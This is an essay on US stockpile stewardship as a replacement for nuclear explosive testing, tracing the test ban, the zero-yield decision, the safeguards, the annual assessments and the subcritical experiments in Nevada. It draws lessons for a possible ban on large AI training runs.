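# Stockpile stewardship as a substitute for nuclear testing, and its lessons for a ban on large AI training runs

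## What nuclear tests were for and what the halt forbids

Stockpile stewardship is the programme through which the United States assesses and maintains its nuclear warheads without exploding them. It dates from the early 1990s, when the country stopped nuclear explosive tests, which are detonations that release energy from a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing, and France stopped a few years later. The United States, Russia and France have all kept their arsenals, relying on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, computer simulation and large laboratory machines. Russia also relies on steady production of warheads. How well these methods replace a test depends on what the test was for.

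Nuclear-armed states have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 American tests between July 1945 and September 1992, including 28 joint tests with Britain. The annual number peaked at 98 in 1962 and was six in 1992. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990, the last American one in September 1992 and the last French one in January 1996.

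### How a two-stage warhead works

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. The first, the primary, contains a plutonium core, called the pit, inside a layer of chemical high explosive. The explosive squeezes the pit until the plutonium can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. A little fusion fuel in the primary then burns and adds a burst of neutrons, a process designers call boosting. A surrounding case traps X-rays from the primary, and their energy sets off the second stage, a fusion stage called the secondary. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes this sequence; its co-author Victor Reis chaired the team that devised stockpile stewardship when he was an assistant secretary of energy.

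A typical American weapon has about 6,000 components, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). A test ban restricts testing only of the part that contains the primary and secondary. Engineers can still test the fuzes, switches and firing circuits, and the missile that carries them, as often as they like.

The nuclear part is the difficult one. Three senior weapon scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design warheads, explained why to Congress in Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. Material inside an exploding warhead moves at millions of miles per hour, at temperatures and pressures above those at the centre of the Sun, and the important events last billionths of a second. No laboratory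 could reproduce those conditions. Computer models only approximated the physics, and an error in an early step grew in each later one. Weapon design was therefore largely empirical, and only a nuclear test gave data on how the whole package performed.

### What tests did

Most tests were for new designs. The U.S. Department of Energy sorts its detonations by main purpose and counts 1,149 of them, more than the number of tests because some tests set off several devices at once. Of these detonations, 890 were "weapons related", meaning they gathered data on nuclear devices. The designs ranged from exploratory ideas to warheads the armed services had ordered, and only a small fraction matched a warhead that later entered service.

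Another 88 detonations were safety experiments. A warhead must not produce a nuclear explosion when a crash or a fire sets off its chemical explosive. The American rule is that if a detonation starts at any single point in that explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million. Designers used calculation and testing to establish that warheads met this standard.

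Another 100 detonations measured the effects of nuclear weapons on military equipment. In a 1972 test in a Nevada tunnel, radiation travelled 2,000 feet down a pipe to chambers that held the experiments, and fast-closing doors then shut out the debris. The remaining 71 were joint tests with Britain, trials of nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation, and explosions for research on detecting underground tests.

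Tests also trained people. Reis and colleagues call them "final exams" for the laboratories' scientists and engineers as well as for the warheads. A designer predicted what a device would do, then learned from the test how far off the prediction was. Miller and colleagues put great weight on this training. They estimated that weapon scientists' judgment could deteriorate within three to five years without tests, and they cited the testing pause of 1958 to 1961.

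Finally, a test was a display of strength. The Soviet Union ended that earlier pause in September 1961, weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, with the largest series of tests up to then. As recently as 2020, some American advocates of a new test argued that it would help in negotiations with Russia and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

Nuclear tests were rarely used to check warheads already in service. In the last decade of American testing, the laboratories tested one stockpile weapon type a year, in what they called stockpile confidence tests. The National Academy of Sciences found that all but two of the units came fresh from the production line, so the tests showed that the factory had built the design correctly but gave no information about ageing. There were also far too few tests to estimate reliability statistically. To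 check warheads in service, the laboratories relied on taking them apart and inspecting them.

Miller and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that one-third of the weapon designs that entered the American stockpile after 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases a test had also revealed the problem. Two recent warheads, one for a submarine-launched missile and one for a cruise missile, had given less than their predicted yield, and the designers could not explain why.

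The National Academy of Sciences accepted that problems had occurred but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. It relied on Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had examined the cases that supporters of testing cited. Nearly all of the problems either could be corrected without a nuclear test or resulted from inadequate testing during development. The failures had also appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into service, which suggests that the defects were there from the start rather than caused by aging. The academy's argument is stronger on this point, since by 2002 the remaining warheads were long past the age at which such defects show up. But Miller and colleagues also made an argument that Kidder's cases do not answer. They conceded that engineers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but said this was possible because the people who judged the repairs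 had years of testing experience. If that is right, a substitute for testing has to maintain the staff's judgment as well as the condition of the warheads.

### From moratoria to treaty

Governments limited testing long before they stopped it. A pause that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so testing moved underground. A 1974 treaty then limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

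The present halt began as a set of separate national decisions. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1991. France suspended its tests in 1992, resumed them in 1995 and ended them permanently in January 1996. The US Congress passed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, which President Clinton extended. The same law barred American underground tests after September 1996 unless another state tested after that date, and India and Pakistan did so in 1998. Since then, the American halt has depended on presidential policy and the country's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

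That treaty is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions everywhere. States negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, but the talks ended in August 1996 without one. The UN General Assembly instead adopted the text by vote on 10 September, which IPPNW, the physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, calls unusual in *30 years later* (2026). The treaty opened for signature two weeks later. By October 2026 it had 188 signatures, and Tonga had become the 179th state to ratify it that July, according to the treaty organisation's release *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (CTBTO, 2026).

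The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, chosen because they took part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying; the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and all three have tested since 1996. Russia ratified and then withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

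"The testing halt" therefore means national moratoria plus a treaty that most states have accepted but that is not yet in force. The halt is under strain, since both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

### What zero yield permits

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and does not define an explosion. For much of the negotiation, the nuclear powers wanted to allow small ones. The Pentagon pressed for tests of up to 500 tons, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. France gave up the idea of a threshold on 10 August 1995, and a day later Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. Under zero yield, a state may not set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. All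 five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises say they read the treaty this way.

The chapter on *Article I* in the State Department's commentary on the treaty lists what the United States may still do. It may model explosions on computers, carry out subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with chemical explosives but start no self-sustaining chain reaction, and use lasers to fuse pellets of fuel a few millimetres across. Such a pellet does release nuclear energy, but the United States had declared in 1975 that a release of this kind, inside a vessel that contains it without damage, does not come from a nuclear explosive device, so the ban on nuclear explosions does not cover it.

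Besides experiments, the list of permitted activities includes designing, developing, producing and remanufacturing warheads and replacing their parts. The treaty therefore allows a new warhead but removes the usual means of proving that it works. It also does not forbid preparations for a test. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban them, partly because such a rule was hard to define or verify, and the United States opposed it to keep its test readiness, the ability to resume explosive tests within a stated time.

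### The cost of restraint

What a state loses by keeping to a ban, its cost of restraint, has four parts.

- **Money.** A state saves the price of its tests but may spend as much or more on whatever replaces them.
- **Confidence in what it has.** Warheads age, parts need replacing, and the people who saw them tested retire.
- **New capability forgone.** The National Academy of Sciences accepted that, without tests, the United States could not certify new designs with the confidence it had in its existing ones. It also judged that designs had approached the limits set by physics by the early 1980s, so this loss was smaller than it would have been in 1955.
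- **Exposure if rivals break out.** A rival may test in secret or leave the ban suddenly. Very small explosions can escape the monitoring network, and the United States accuses China and Russia of having conducted some, which both deny.

A halt to testing affects some states more than others. Miller and colleagues warned in 1987 that nobody could ensure a test ban would weaken the American and Soviet arsenals equally. The difference can also favour a state that refrains from testing. One analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service argued that renewed testing would mainly help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has run more tests than any other country and has better computers.

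A substitute can make a ban easier to keep in two ways. It can preserve what a party already has, as when engineers inspect an old warhead and replace a worn part with one of the same tested design. It can also provide what the ban was meant to prevent, as a simulation would if it were good enough to certify a radically new warhead that nobody had ever exploded. In the second case, the ban is easier to keep only because it no longer prevents much. The same computer can serve both purposes, so the equipment alone does not determine which kind of substitute a state has built.

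The judgment also depends on the purpose of the ban, which its supporters never agreed on. *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020), a retrospective from a Livermore policy centre, describes three views from the negotiations of the late 1970s. Some hoped that states unable to test would lose the ability to maintain their arsenals and eventually disarm. Others wanted to prevent new states from acquiring weapons and existing powers from improving theirs. A third group wanted to cap the race for better weapons while each side kept its deterrent. A substitute for testing that only preserves existing weapons would defeat the first group's purpose, but it makes the ban acceptable to the third.

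A possible ban on large AI training runs raises the same questions. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on large amounts of data. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and developers have made models more capable in large part by using more of it. A training-run ban would forbid runs above a set amount of compute. Like the test ban, it would prohibit one large and distinct activity and leave the surrounding research free, so developers could look for substitutes. They could improve their algorithms to get more from each operation, or use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. But a nuclear test checks a design that a factory then builds, whereas a training run makes the model itself. A company that stopped training would keep every model it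 had, and a stored model does not corrode. The main harms to the company would be missing out on new capability and being exposed to rivals, and a substitute that only preserves existing capability would do least to reduce these.

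## The American decision to replace tests with laboratory science, 1992 to 1999

In 1992 Congress moved to end American nuclear testing in stages. Senators Mark Hatfield, Jim Exon and George Mitchell attached an amendment to an energy spending bill, *H.R. 5373*, that halted testing for nine months and then allowed up to 15 more tests before a final stop on 30 September 1996. Nearly all of those tests had to involve warheads with modern safety features, such as a chemical explosive that is hard to set off by accident or a pit that withstands fire. Britain could conduct some of them. The law also required the president to plan for a worldwide ban by the same date, so the last tests would prepare the arsenal for the end of testing.

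After asking the National Security Council how many tests the country should carry out and whether it should support a comprehensive ban, President Clinton announced on 3 July 1993 that he was giving up the 15 tests (White House, *Radio Address by the President*, 1993). He accepted that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but judged that they would lead other countries to resume testing and undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He extended the moratorium to at least September 1994, told the Energy Department to stay able to test, and promised to "explore other means" of keeping confidence in the warheads.

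### The plan that Reis's team drew up

The small team that Victor Reis chaired worked out those other means. Most of its members came from the weapons laboratories, whose staff stood to lose most from a test ban. Two came from each of the design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and two from Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. One of the Livermore members was George Miller, the lead author of the 1987 report that had warned Congress against a test ban. In March 1992 he was still telling a House panel that "we are not ready today for significantly reduced nuclear test limits." He quotes the line in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller 2025), a later defence of the programme.

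The team assumed that the arsenal would shrink to between 1,500 and 5,000 warheads over 20 years and that the types of warhead would stay much the same. According to Reis and colleagues, the team wanted scientists to understand nuclear explosions well enough to find and correct any fault that appeared in those warheads. It also wanted the scientists to be able to advise the president on whether the country needed to test again, and to carry out the test if it did.

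The plan gave each laboratory a supercomputer and one large new project: a giant laser for Livermore, an X-ray machine for Los Alamos to photograph imploding mock-ups of the primary, and a microelectronics complex for Sandia. The team expected all this to cost about as much as testing had. The new machines were meant to help solve problems in the stockpile. Building and running them would also show other countries that American weapon scientists were still competent.

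Congress put the programme into law in the defence act for fiscal year 1994, with the stated aim of preserving the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons.

### The zero-yield decision

Outside reviewers examined the plan next. The most influential came from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on defence. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired its first review, *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994), which endorsed the approach. Greg Mello, a disarmament campaigner in New Mexico, objected in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995) that the Energy Department had never asked the panel which projects were essential or which gave the best value. He also pointed out that several members, including Drell, had close ties to the department.

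By the summer of 1995 the open question was whether a treaty should allow very small tests. American negotiators had spent 18 months proposing to ban everything except hydronuclear tests, which release less energy than four pounds of TNT. Robert Bell, the White House official for defence policy, explained why the Pentagon wanted a 500-ton limit in *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). Every agency agreed that the country would not need to test once the new programme was complete, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried that before then engineers might find a fault in a vital warhead so basic that they had to re-engineer the whole design. It wanted to be able to check the new design with a test large enough to show that boosting had begun.

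A second JASON panel considered this case in *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995). It reviewed each warhead type that would stay in service and its performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield expected from the primary and the lowest yield the weapon needs. The panel found every margin adequate and identified simple ways to widen them, such as refilling the boost gas more often. It accepted that a 500-ton test could add some confidence in a rebuilt primary. But the parts that most needed checking would be made years or decades later, so the tests would have to go on indefinitely, and the treaty would limit the size of tests rather than ban them. The panel saw little value in smaller tests, and noted that a hydronuclear test required drastic changes to the implosion it was supposed to check. If a warhead developed a fault serious enough to need a nuclear test, a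 useful test would exceed about 10 kilotons, some 20 times the Pentagon's figure. In that case, the panel recommended using the clause, standard in American arms treaties, that lets a country withdraw to protect its "supreme national interest".

Drell and another member of the panel briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 27 July, and Physics Today called the panel's statement on withdrawal a major turning point for the military leadership. On 11 August Clinton announced the zero-yield decision in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995) and promised to consider withdrawal if a vital warhead failed. Bell said that there had been very little chance of negotiating a 500-ton limit, and that the pledge dealt with the same problem with less diplomatic damage. The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers, while Bell called the decision a unanimous recommendation.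 Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon accepted the pledge after losing its first choice.

The withdrawal pledge gave better technical protection than permission for small tests would have, because a country that has left the treaty can test at any yield. But the pledge is politically much harder to use, because withdrawal would mean publicly abandoning a treaty the United States had spent years promoting, whereas a small permitted test could have passed as routine.

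### What each party got, and the payoff argument

The laboratories lost the test site. Miller said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000) that "careers were made and broken" there. In return, each laboratory got a major project, and together they got a mission that would need their scientists for decades. The military gave up its 500-ton tests and got a yearly assessment of every warhead type, with a promise of action if an assessment was bad. Clinton committed future budgets to the programme and got a treaty he could sign with the laboratory directors' support. The United States was the first country to sign it, on 24 September 1996.

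*The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, which Mello and his co-authors wrote for Issues in Science and Technology while the treaty awaited a Senate vote, called the same exchange a "political payoff". They argued that the laboratories had helped block comprehensive test bans for decades, and that the government bought their acquiescence by promising the laboratories and factories $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Weapons spending had fallen to $3.2 billion in 1995. A Senate staffer told them that the giant laser deserved no money, but that his senator would not get in the way of the treaty.

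They also argued that the warheads did not need most of the programme. The JASON scientists had found the primaries reliable, and the secondaries had shown almost no problems. Replacing a cracked component gives more confidence than calculating the effect of the crack. Mello and his co-authors proposed to inspect the warheads, remake worn parts to the original designs and drop the rest of the programme. They estimated that this, together with smaller nuclear forces, would save about $2.6 billion a year. They also feared that the new machines would leave the laboratories better able to design weapons than before the treaty, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

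Their account of the politics fits the record. Laboratory officials made up most of the planning team, and each laboratory got a project. The case against the technical programme is weaker, and a payoff to the laboratories could still be a sound way to maintain the arsenal. Drell and colleagues warned that new parts might have to come from changed manufacturing processes, and that small changes could add up until a warhead's margin was too thin. Judging whether a new part is as good as the old one takes experiments and skilled people. That supports having a research programme, but it does not establish that the country needed this one, with its giant laser. Mello's earlier complaint that nobody had asked the panel to rank the projects still applies.

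The payoff to the laboratories also made a test ban easier for their directors to accept, which cheap remanufacturing could not have done. The directors were the people best placed to block the treaty, because the Senate and the military gave great weight to their judgment. A ban that ruined the laboratories would therefore have had little chance.

### The six safeguards

Clinton attached six conditions to American membership of the treaty. Officials called them safeguards, and the practice was old. The Joint Chiefs had demanded four safeguards in 1963 as the price of supporting the ban on tests in the atmosphere, and President Kennedy's written assurance that he would honour them helped win over the Senate, as Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, recounts. The first safeguard of 1963 was an aggressive programme of underground tests. In Clinton's version, which the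 White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) sets out, laboratory science takes its place:

1. The government runs a stockpile stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments, in order to keep a high level of confidence in the warheads.
2. It maintains modern nuclear laboratories that can attract and keep good scientists.
3. It keeps a basic ability to resume nuclear tests if the treaty ceases to bind the United States.
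4. It continues research on better ways to monitor the treaty.
5. It gathers intelligence on other countries' nuclear arsenals and programmes.
6. If the secretaries of defense and energy tell the president that they can no longer certify a warhead type vital to deterrence, the president, in consultation with Congress, "would be prepared" to withdraw and test.

The programme and the laboratories depend on annual budgets, which no president can guarantee. Livermore's director, Tarter, complained in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1999) that Congress had provided less than was requested for the programme every year so far. But Medalia calculated that over the longer period from 1996 to 2008, Congress gave an average of 1.9 per cent more than presidents requested.

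Readiness to test has tended to weaken over time. The 1963 safeguard required the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly. President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability" in 1976, and in 1993 Congress barred spending on it. Clinton's safeguard on underground tests also requires only a basic capability and sets no deadline.

When Clinton announced the zero-yield decision, he admitted that very small tests were difficult to detect, and the promise of better monitoring was a response to that problem. Critics still raise it. A contributor to the 2025 *Proceedings* of the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington think tank, relies on the American accusations against Russia and China to argue that both have tested in secret for years. Stockpile stewardship offers no protection against secret testing, so the package also needed monitoring and intelligence.

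The safeguard the military cared about most was the withdrawal clause. In 1995 it applied if the secretaries lost confidence in a warhead's "safety and reliability". The 1997 text changed this to "safety or reliability", so doubt about either one was enough, but the president still promised only to be prepared to withdraw. Medalia noticed that the safeguards covered research on warheads but not the factories that make them, probably because in 1963 the factories were fairly new and running at full capacity. By 2009 one factory relied on a steam plant that had run continuously since 1954.

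### How the annual assessment works

The withdrawal pledge only matters if someone is willing to report that a warhead has failed. According to Reis, the central worry from the start was whether political pressure not to test would "override technical and military judgments". The yearly assessment is meant to record those judgments before politicians can influence them.

Each laboratory first collects everything known about the warhead types in its care, from inspections of dismantled weapons to physics calculations. The design team responsible for a warhead presents its conclusions to the laboratory's director, who questions them. The director also hears from a team at the other design laboratory and from an internal "red team" that looks for mistakes. Miller, who directed Livermore from 2006, writes that these reviewers do their own calculations and form their own view of the evidence.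 The commander of Strategic Command, the military officer responsible for American nuclear forces, has a separate panel of experts and weighs its advice against the missions the warheads must perform.

The three directors and the commander then each send the president an independent assessment, through the secretaries of energy and defense. Each must state whether the country needs a nuclear test to keep adequate confidence in its warheads. Because they report separately, any disagreement among them appears in writing.

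Their independence is limited because all four work from the same data, so if the measurements miss a fault, all four will miss it. Critics on opposite sides also distrust the people making these judgements. Mark Schneider, who argued for renewed testing in a 2025 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, calls certification a "quasi-political exercise" and says the laboratories have acquired vested interests. Mello and his co-authors, who wanted less weapons work, complained that the programme replaced objective measures of reliability with a feeling of confidence held only by the laboratories.

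Miller answers that certification always rested on expert judgment, since the laboratories almost never tested a warhead in the form the military would use. He is right about the history, but this only partly answers the complaint. A nuclear test could show a designer's colleagues within a fraction of a second that the designer's judgment was wrong, and no laboratory review can do that as decisively.

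### The Senate debate of 1999

The treaty faced trouble in the Senate from the beginning. A week before the zero-yield announcement, Exon tried to strip a programme of hydronuclear experiments from a defence bill, but the Senate voted 56 to 44 to fund such tests, according to the Congressional Record. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed out at the time that Clinton would need 23 more votes to reach the two-thirds required for a treaty.

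Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and the Senate voted on it two years later with little preparation. Senators agreed to hold hearings in the first week of October 1999, followed by up to ten hours of general debate and then the vote. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), it quickly became clear that the treaty was far short of the votes it needed, and many senators on both sides tried to postpone the decision. But the schedule had been set by unanimous consent, and several senators refused to change it.

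The Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) held a hearing on 7 October on whether stockpile stewardship could replace testing. All three laboratory directors testified, and USIA (1999), the government's information agency, described them as cautiously optimistic. Tarter said the programme had an excellent chance of success but was "not a sure thing". He called it a race against time, because the new tools had to be ready within about a decade, before the scientists with test experience retired. Several of the large machines were late and over budget, and warheads needed more refurbishment than planned. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported ratification, but only "with the safeguards package".

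Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who between them had served as national security adviser, secretary of state and director of central intelligence, wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to object. They supported the research but thought nobody had shown that the United States could maintain its warheads without tests over the long term. They called the programme "not sufficiently mature" to judge how well it could replace testing, even with adequate funding, which they considered far from certain. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, argued that confidence in the warheads had been falling slowly since 1992. He said stewardship might halt the decline around 2010, but nobody could know how far confidence would have fallen by then.

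Tarter's testimony largely supports the objection that the programme was immature, and Reis and colleagues later conceded that scepticism was "arguably justified" at the time. The safeguards were hardly in dispute. When Senate Democrats proposed to make them binding on future presidents, Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, replied, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate adopted them by unanimous consent and then rejected the treaty by 51 to 48, with one senator voting present. Reis blamed the defeat on the failure to debate the treaty and the safeguards as a single package. But opponents could accept every safeguard and still doubt that the research programme would work or that the United States could detect cheating.

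The binding version of the safeguards never took effect because the Senate rejected the treaty. The United States continued the moratorium and stockpile stewardship, its substitute for testing, without the treaty that had justified the substitute. Political support for the programme was uncertain for a time, and the House tried to cut $600 million from its budget for 2000.

### What thirty years of assessments have settled

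None of the assessments has called for a nuclear test. The Department of Energy (2015) counted 19 of them in its history of the programme, and Miller wrote in November 2025 that they still reached the same conclusion. By 2016 the laboratories had also built all the major tools that Reis's team had recommended. The programme's long record now answers the objection from Scowcroft, Kissinger and Deutch that it was too young to judge. Miller opposed further limits on testing in 1992, but he now believes that the laboratories have found the means he then thought were missing. His change of mind is also some evidence for the programme, though he is not a neutral witness because he helped to design it.

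The record of favourable assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because one would expect the same record if the warheads were sound or if directors found it hard to deliver bad news. The best reason to trust it is that the laboratories do report defects. Tarter told the Senate in 1999 that the stockpile needed more "care and feeding" than expected, and engineers have refurbished several warhead types since then. So far, the assessors have judged that they can fix each problem without a nuclear explosion.

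The letter's doubts about the long term are harder to dismiss. Miller himself says that the method is valid only while changes to a warhead stay close to tested designs and leave enough margin. Refurbished warheads meet that condition, but the laboratories are now starting on designs that differ from tested ones in some details. Judging warheads will therefore become harder at the same time as the last people with test experience leave. Miller also says that no single simulation method can yet reproduce the whole record of past tests.

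Miller lists three remaining risks: a fragile production complex, lost skill at making major changes to warheads, and overconfidence at the laboratories. The first is the gap that Medalia found in the safeguards. Miller doubts that a few demonstration tests would reduce overconfidence, since they would probably succeed and make scientists more confident. He recommends a thorough outside review with access to the classified data, and says the last such review took place in 1999.

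The withdrawal pledge is also untried. In thirty years of favourable assessments, no director or commander has told a president that a vital warhead needs a nuclear test, so nobody knows whether a president would order one.

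## Subcritical experiments in Nevada

The laboratory directors who report to the president each year need to know how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it. Since 1992 they have learned this from subcritical experiments in tunnels beneath the old Nevada test site. Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist who coordinates the instruments, calls the experiments "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium" in Gibson's *Answers from underground* (2025), an article in the laboratory's magazine.

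### Why the plutonium does not explode

Whether plutonium explodes depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If a thousand nuclei split at once and each fission causes 0.5 more, about one nucleus splits in the tenth round. At 0.9, about 350 do. In both cases the reaction dies out, and the plutonium is called subcritical. At exactly 1 the reaction sustains itself, and at 1.1 about 2,600 nuclei split in the tenth round and the number keeps growing.

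That average rises as the plutonium gets denser, which is why a warhead's explosive can set off a chain reaction by squeezing the pit. It also depends on the amount and shape of the plutonium, and designers of a subcritical experiment choose all three so that the average stays below one even at the moment of greatest compression. Some experiments implode the plutonium as a warhead's primary does, while others drive flat pieces of it, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

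The zero-yield standard allows some nuclei to split in a subcritical experiment because the reaction fades. Two days after an experiment in May 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, stated that this experiment and all 33 before it had met the standard (NNSA, 2024).

A nuclear test gave designers a result for the whole device, which no subcritical experiment can do, but it did not require them to know why the device worked. Joseph Martz, who joined Los Alamos in the testing era, told Gibson that testing was "the world's biggest shortcut". A subcritical experiment stops short of a nuclear explosion, and instruments record in detail how the metal behaves up to that point. Lasers track the speed and position of the shock wave, and X-ray machines photograph the implosion from outside. A typical experiment has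 about ten such systems feeding several hundred channels of data, which the crew tries to time to the nanosecond.

Scientists can now compress plutonium that has aged for decades, so subcritical experiments can also answer questions about aging that the old stockpile tests rarely answered. The experiments cannot show the later stages of a warhead's detonation, such as boosting or the firing of the secondary. Scientists simulate those stages on computers and check the simulations against the new measurements and the records of old tests.

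### From a test shaft to a laboratory

The experiments take place at a shaft that crews drilled in 1968 for a nuclear test that was cancelled. Twenty years later, miners dug a horizontal tunnel from the shaft for another test, Ledoux, which took place in 1990. After the 1992 testing moratorium, Ron Cosimi, a Los Alamos engineer who had directed underground tests, suggested using the tunnels for a new kind of experiment. The Energy Department expanded the site during the 1990s and named it U1a, after the shaft. In 2024 it became the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation, or PULSE.

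The underground laboratory now has nearly two miles of tunnels about 1,000 feet below the desert. The Nevada National Security Site, as the test site is now called, describes it in the fact sheet *Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE)* as the only place in the country for subcritical experiments with as much plutonium as a weapon would use.

In the first experiments, each test space could be used only once. Miners cut an alcove into a tunnel wall, scientists fired the device there, and crews filled the alcove with grout to seal in radioactive material. Later, crews bored a small vertical shaft in the tunnel floor, lowered the device into it and packed the hole with dirt, gravel, grout and concrete. For the next shot, they moved 20 feet along the tunnel and dug again.

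In 2003 the site installed Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines that photograph the plutonium at two moments during an experiment. Planners meant to use Cygnus once, but it has stayed for more than 20 years because the experiments moved into steel vessels that contain the blast and the plutonium. The vessels stand next to Cygnus in a mined chamber called the zero room. After each experiment, workers move the used vessel to the end of a tunnel and encase it in concrete, so the room and the X-ray machines can be used again.

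### The count and the pace

The United States carried out its first subcritical experiment in 1997 and its 34th on 14 May 2024. The pace was much faster in the early years. Pollux was the 27th experiment, and the one before it took place in February 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratories therefore carried out 26 experiments in about the first 14 years and eight in the next 13.

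The laboratories learned more from the later experiments than the count suggests. An NNSA official said that a new instrument on Pollux had collected more data than all the earlier experiments combined. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025) lists 19 steps in an experiment, from choosing the physics question to analysing the data, and puts the whole process at more than five years in some cases. A council of the laboratories and the Nevada site usually schedules an experiment five to ten years ahead.

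Schedules also slip. In 2023 a Livermore official expected to fire the first experiment in the lab's Nimble series that August, according to Defense Daily's *Livermore's Next Subcritical Test Coming This Year*, but it was not fired until May 2024. In late 2024 site officials told the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor that the next experiment would follow in April 2025. That November, Exchange Monitor's *Trump* (2025) still gave May 2024 as the date of the last publicly known experiment, and reported that NNSA's former acting head did not comment when asked whether the April experiment had happened.

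*A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025) reported that Los Alamos was preparing five more subcritical experiments. The lab planned to carry out the first in early 2026 using Cygnus, and the other four depended on a machine that was still under construction. The test director had been preparing the series since 2018. NNSA announced in 2023 that it would carry out subcritical experiments more often, but the public record up to late 2025 showed no increase.

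### Surrogate metal at DARHT

The laboratories also run hydrodynamic experiments, which replace the plutonium with a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. The explosive drives this metal so hard that it flows like a liquid, as the imploding pit would. Los Alamos runs these experiments above ground at the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT). Two large X-ray machines there record three-dimensional images of full-scale mock-ups of a warhead's trigger, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *National Security, Weapons Science*.

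Livermore, Los Alamos and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment planned a series called Sierra Nevada in which five hydrodynamic experiments would lead up to one subcritical experiment, R&D World reported. The hydrodynamic experiments use mock-ups, so the team can find its mistakes before it uses any plutonium.

Surrogates imitate some properties of plutonium imperfectly, and laboratory scientists told GAO that this limits the questions they can answer about the stockpile. DARHT can photograph the last stage of an implosion, but safety rules bar plutonium there because the facility is above ground. Cygnus can photograph plutonium but lacks the energy to penetrate the dense metal of the last stage, so neither machine can show plutonium just before a chain reaction would begin.

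This gap became more important as the warheads changed. The laboratories built their computer models on data from old nuclear tests, but warheads now contain older plutonium and, after refurbishment, some parts that differ from those tested. In 2014 NNSA and the laboratories concluded that they needed new measurements of the late stage to keep the models reliable. JASON, the scientific panel that had advised on zero yield in 1995, reviewed the case in 2016 and agreed.

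### What ZEUS and Scorpius add

NNSA is building two machines at PULSE to make those measurements. ZEUS, the Z-Pinch Experimental Underground System, will measure how close the imploding plutonium comes to a chain reaction. It works in four steps:

1. A strong pulse of current heats and compresses a gas of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until some of the nuclei fuse and release a burst of neutrons.
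2. The neutrons hit the plutonium just as the explosive is compressing it, and split some of its nuclei.
3. Each fission gives off gamma rays, which reach a wall of detectors about nine square metres in area.
4. Scientists work out from the gamma rays how fast the fissions are dying away. The more slowly they fade, the closer the plutonium is to sustaining a reaction.

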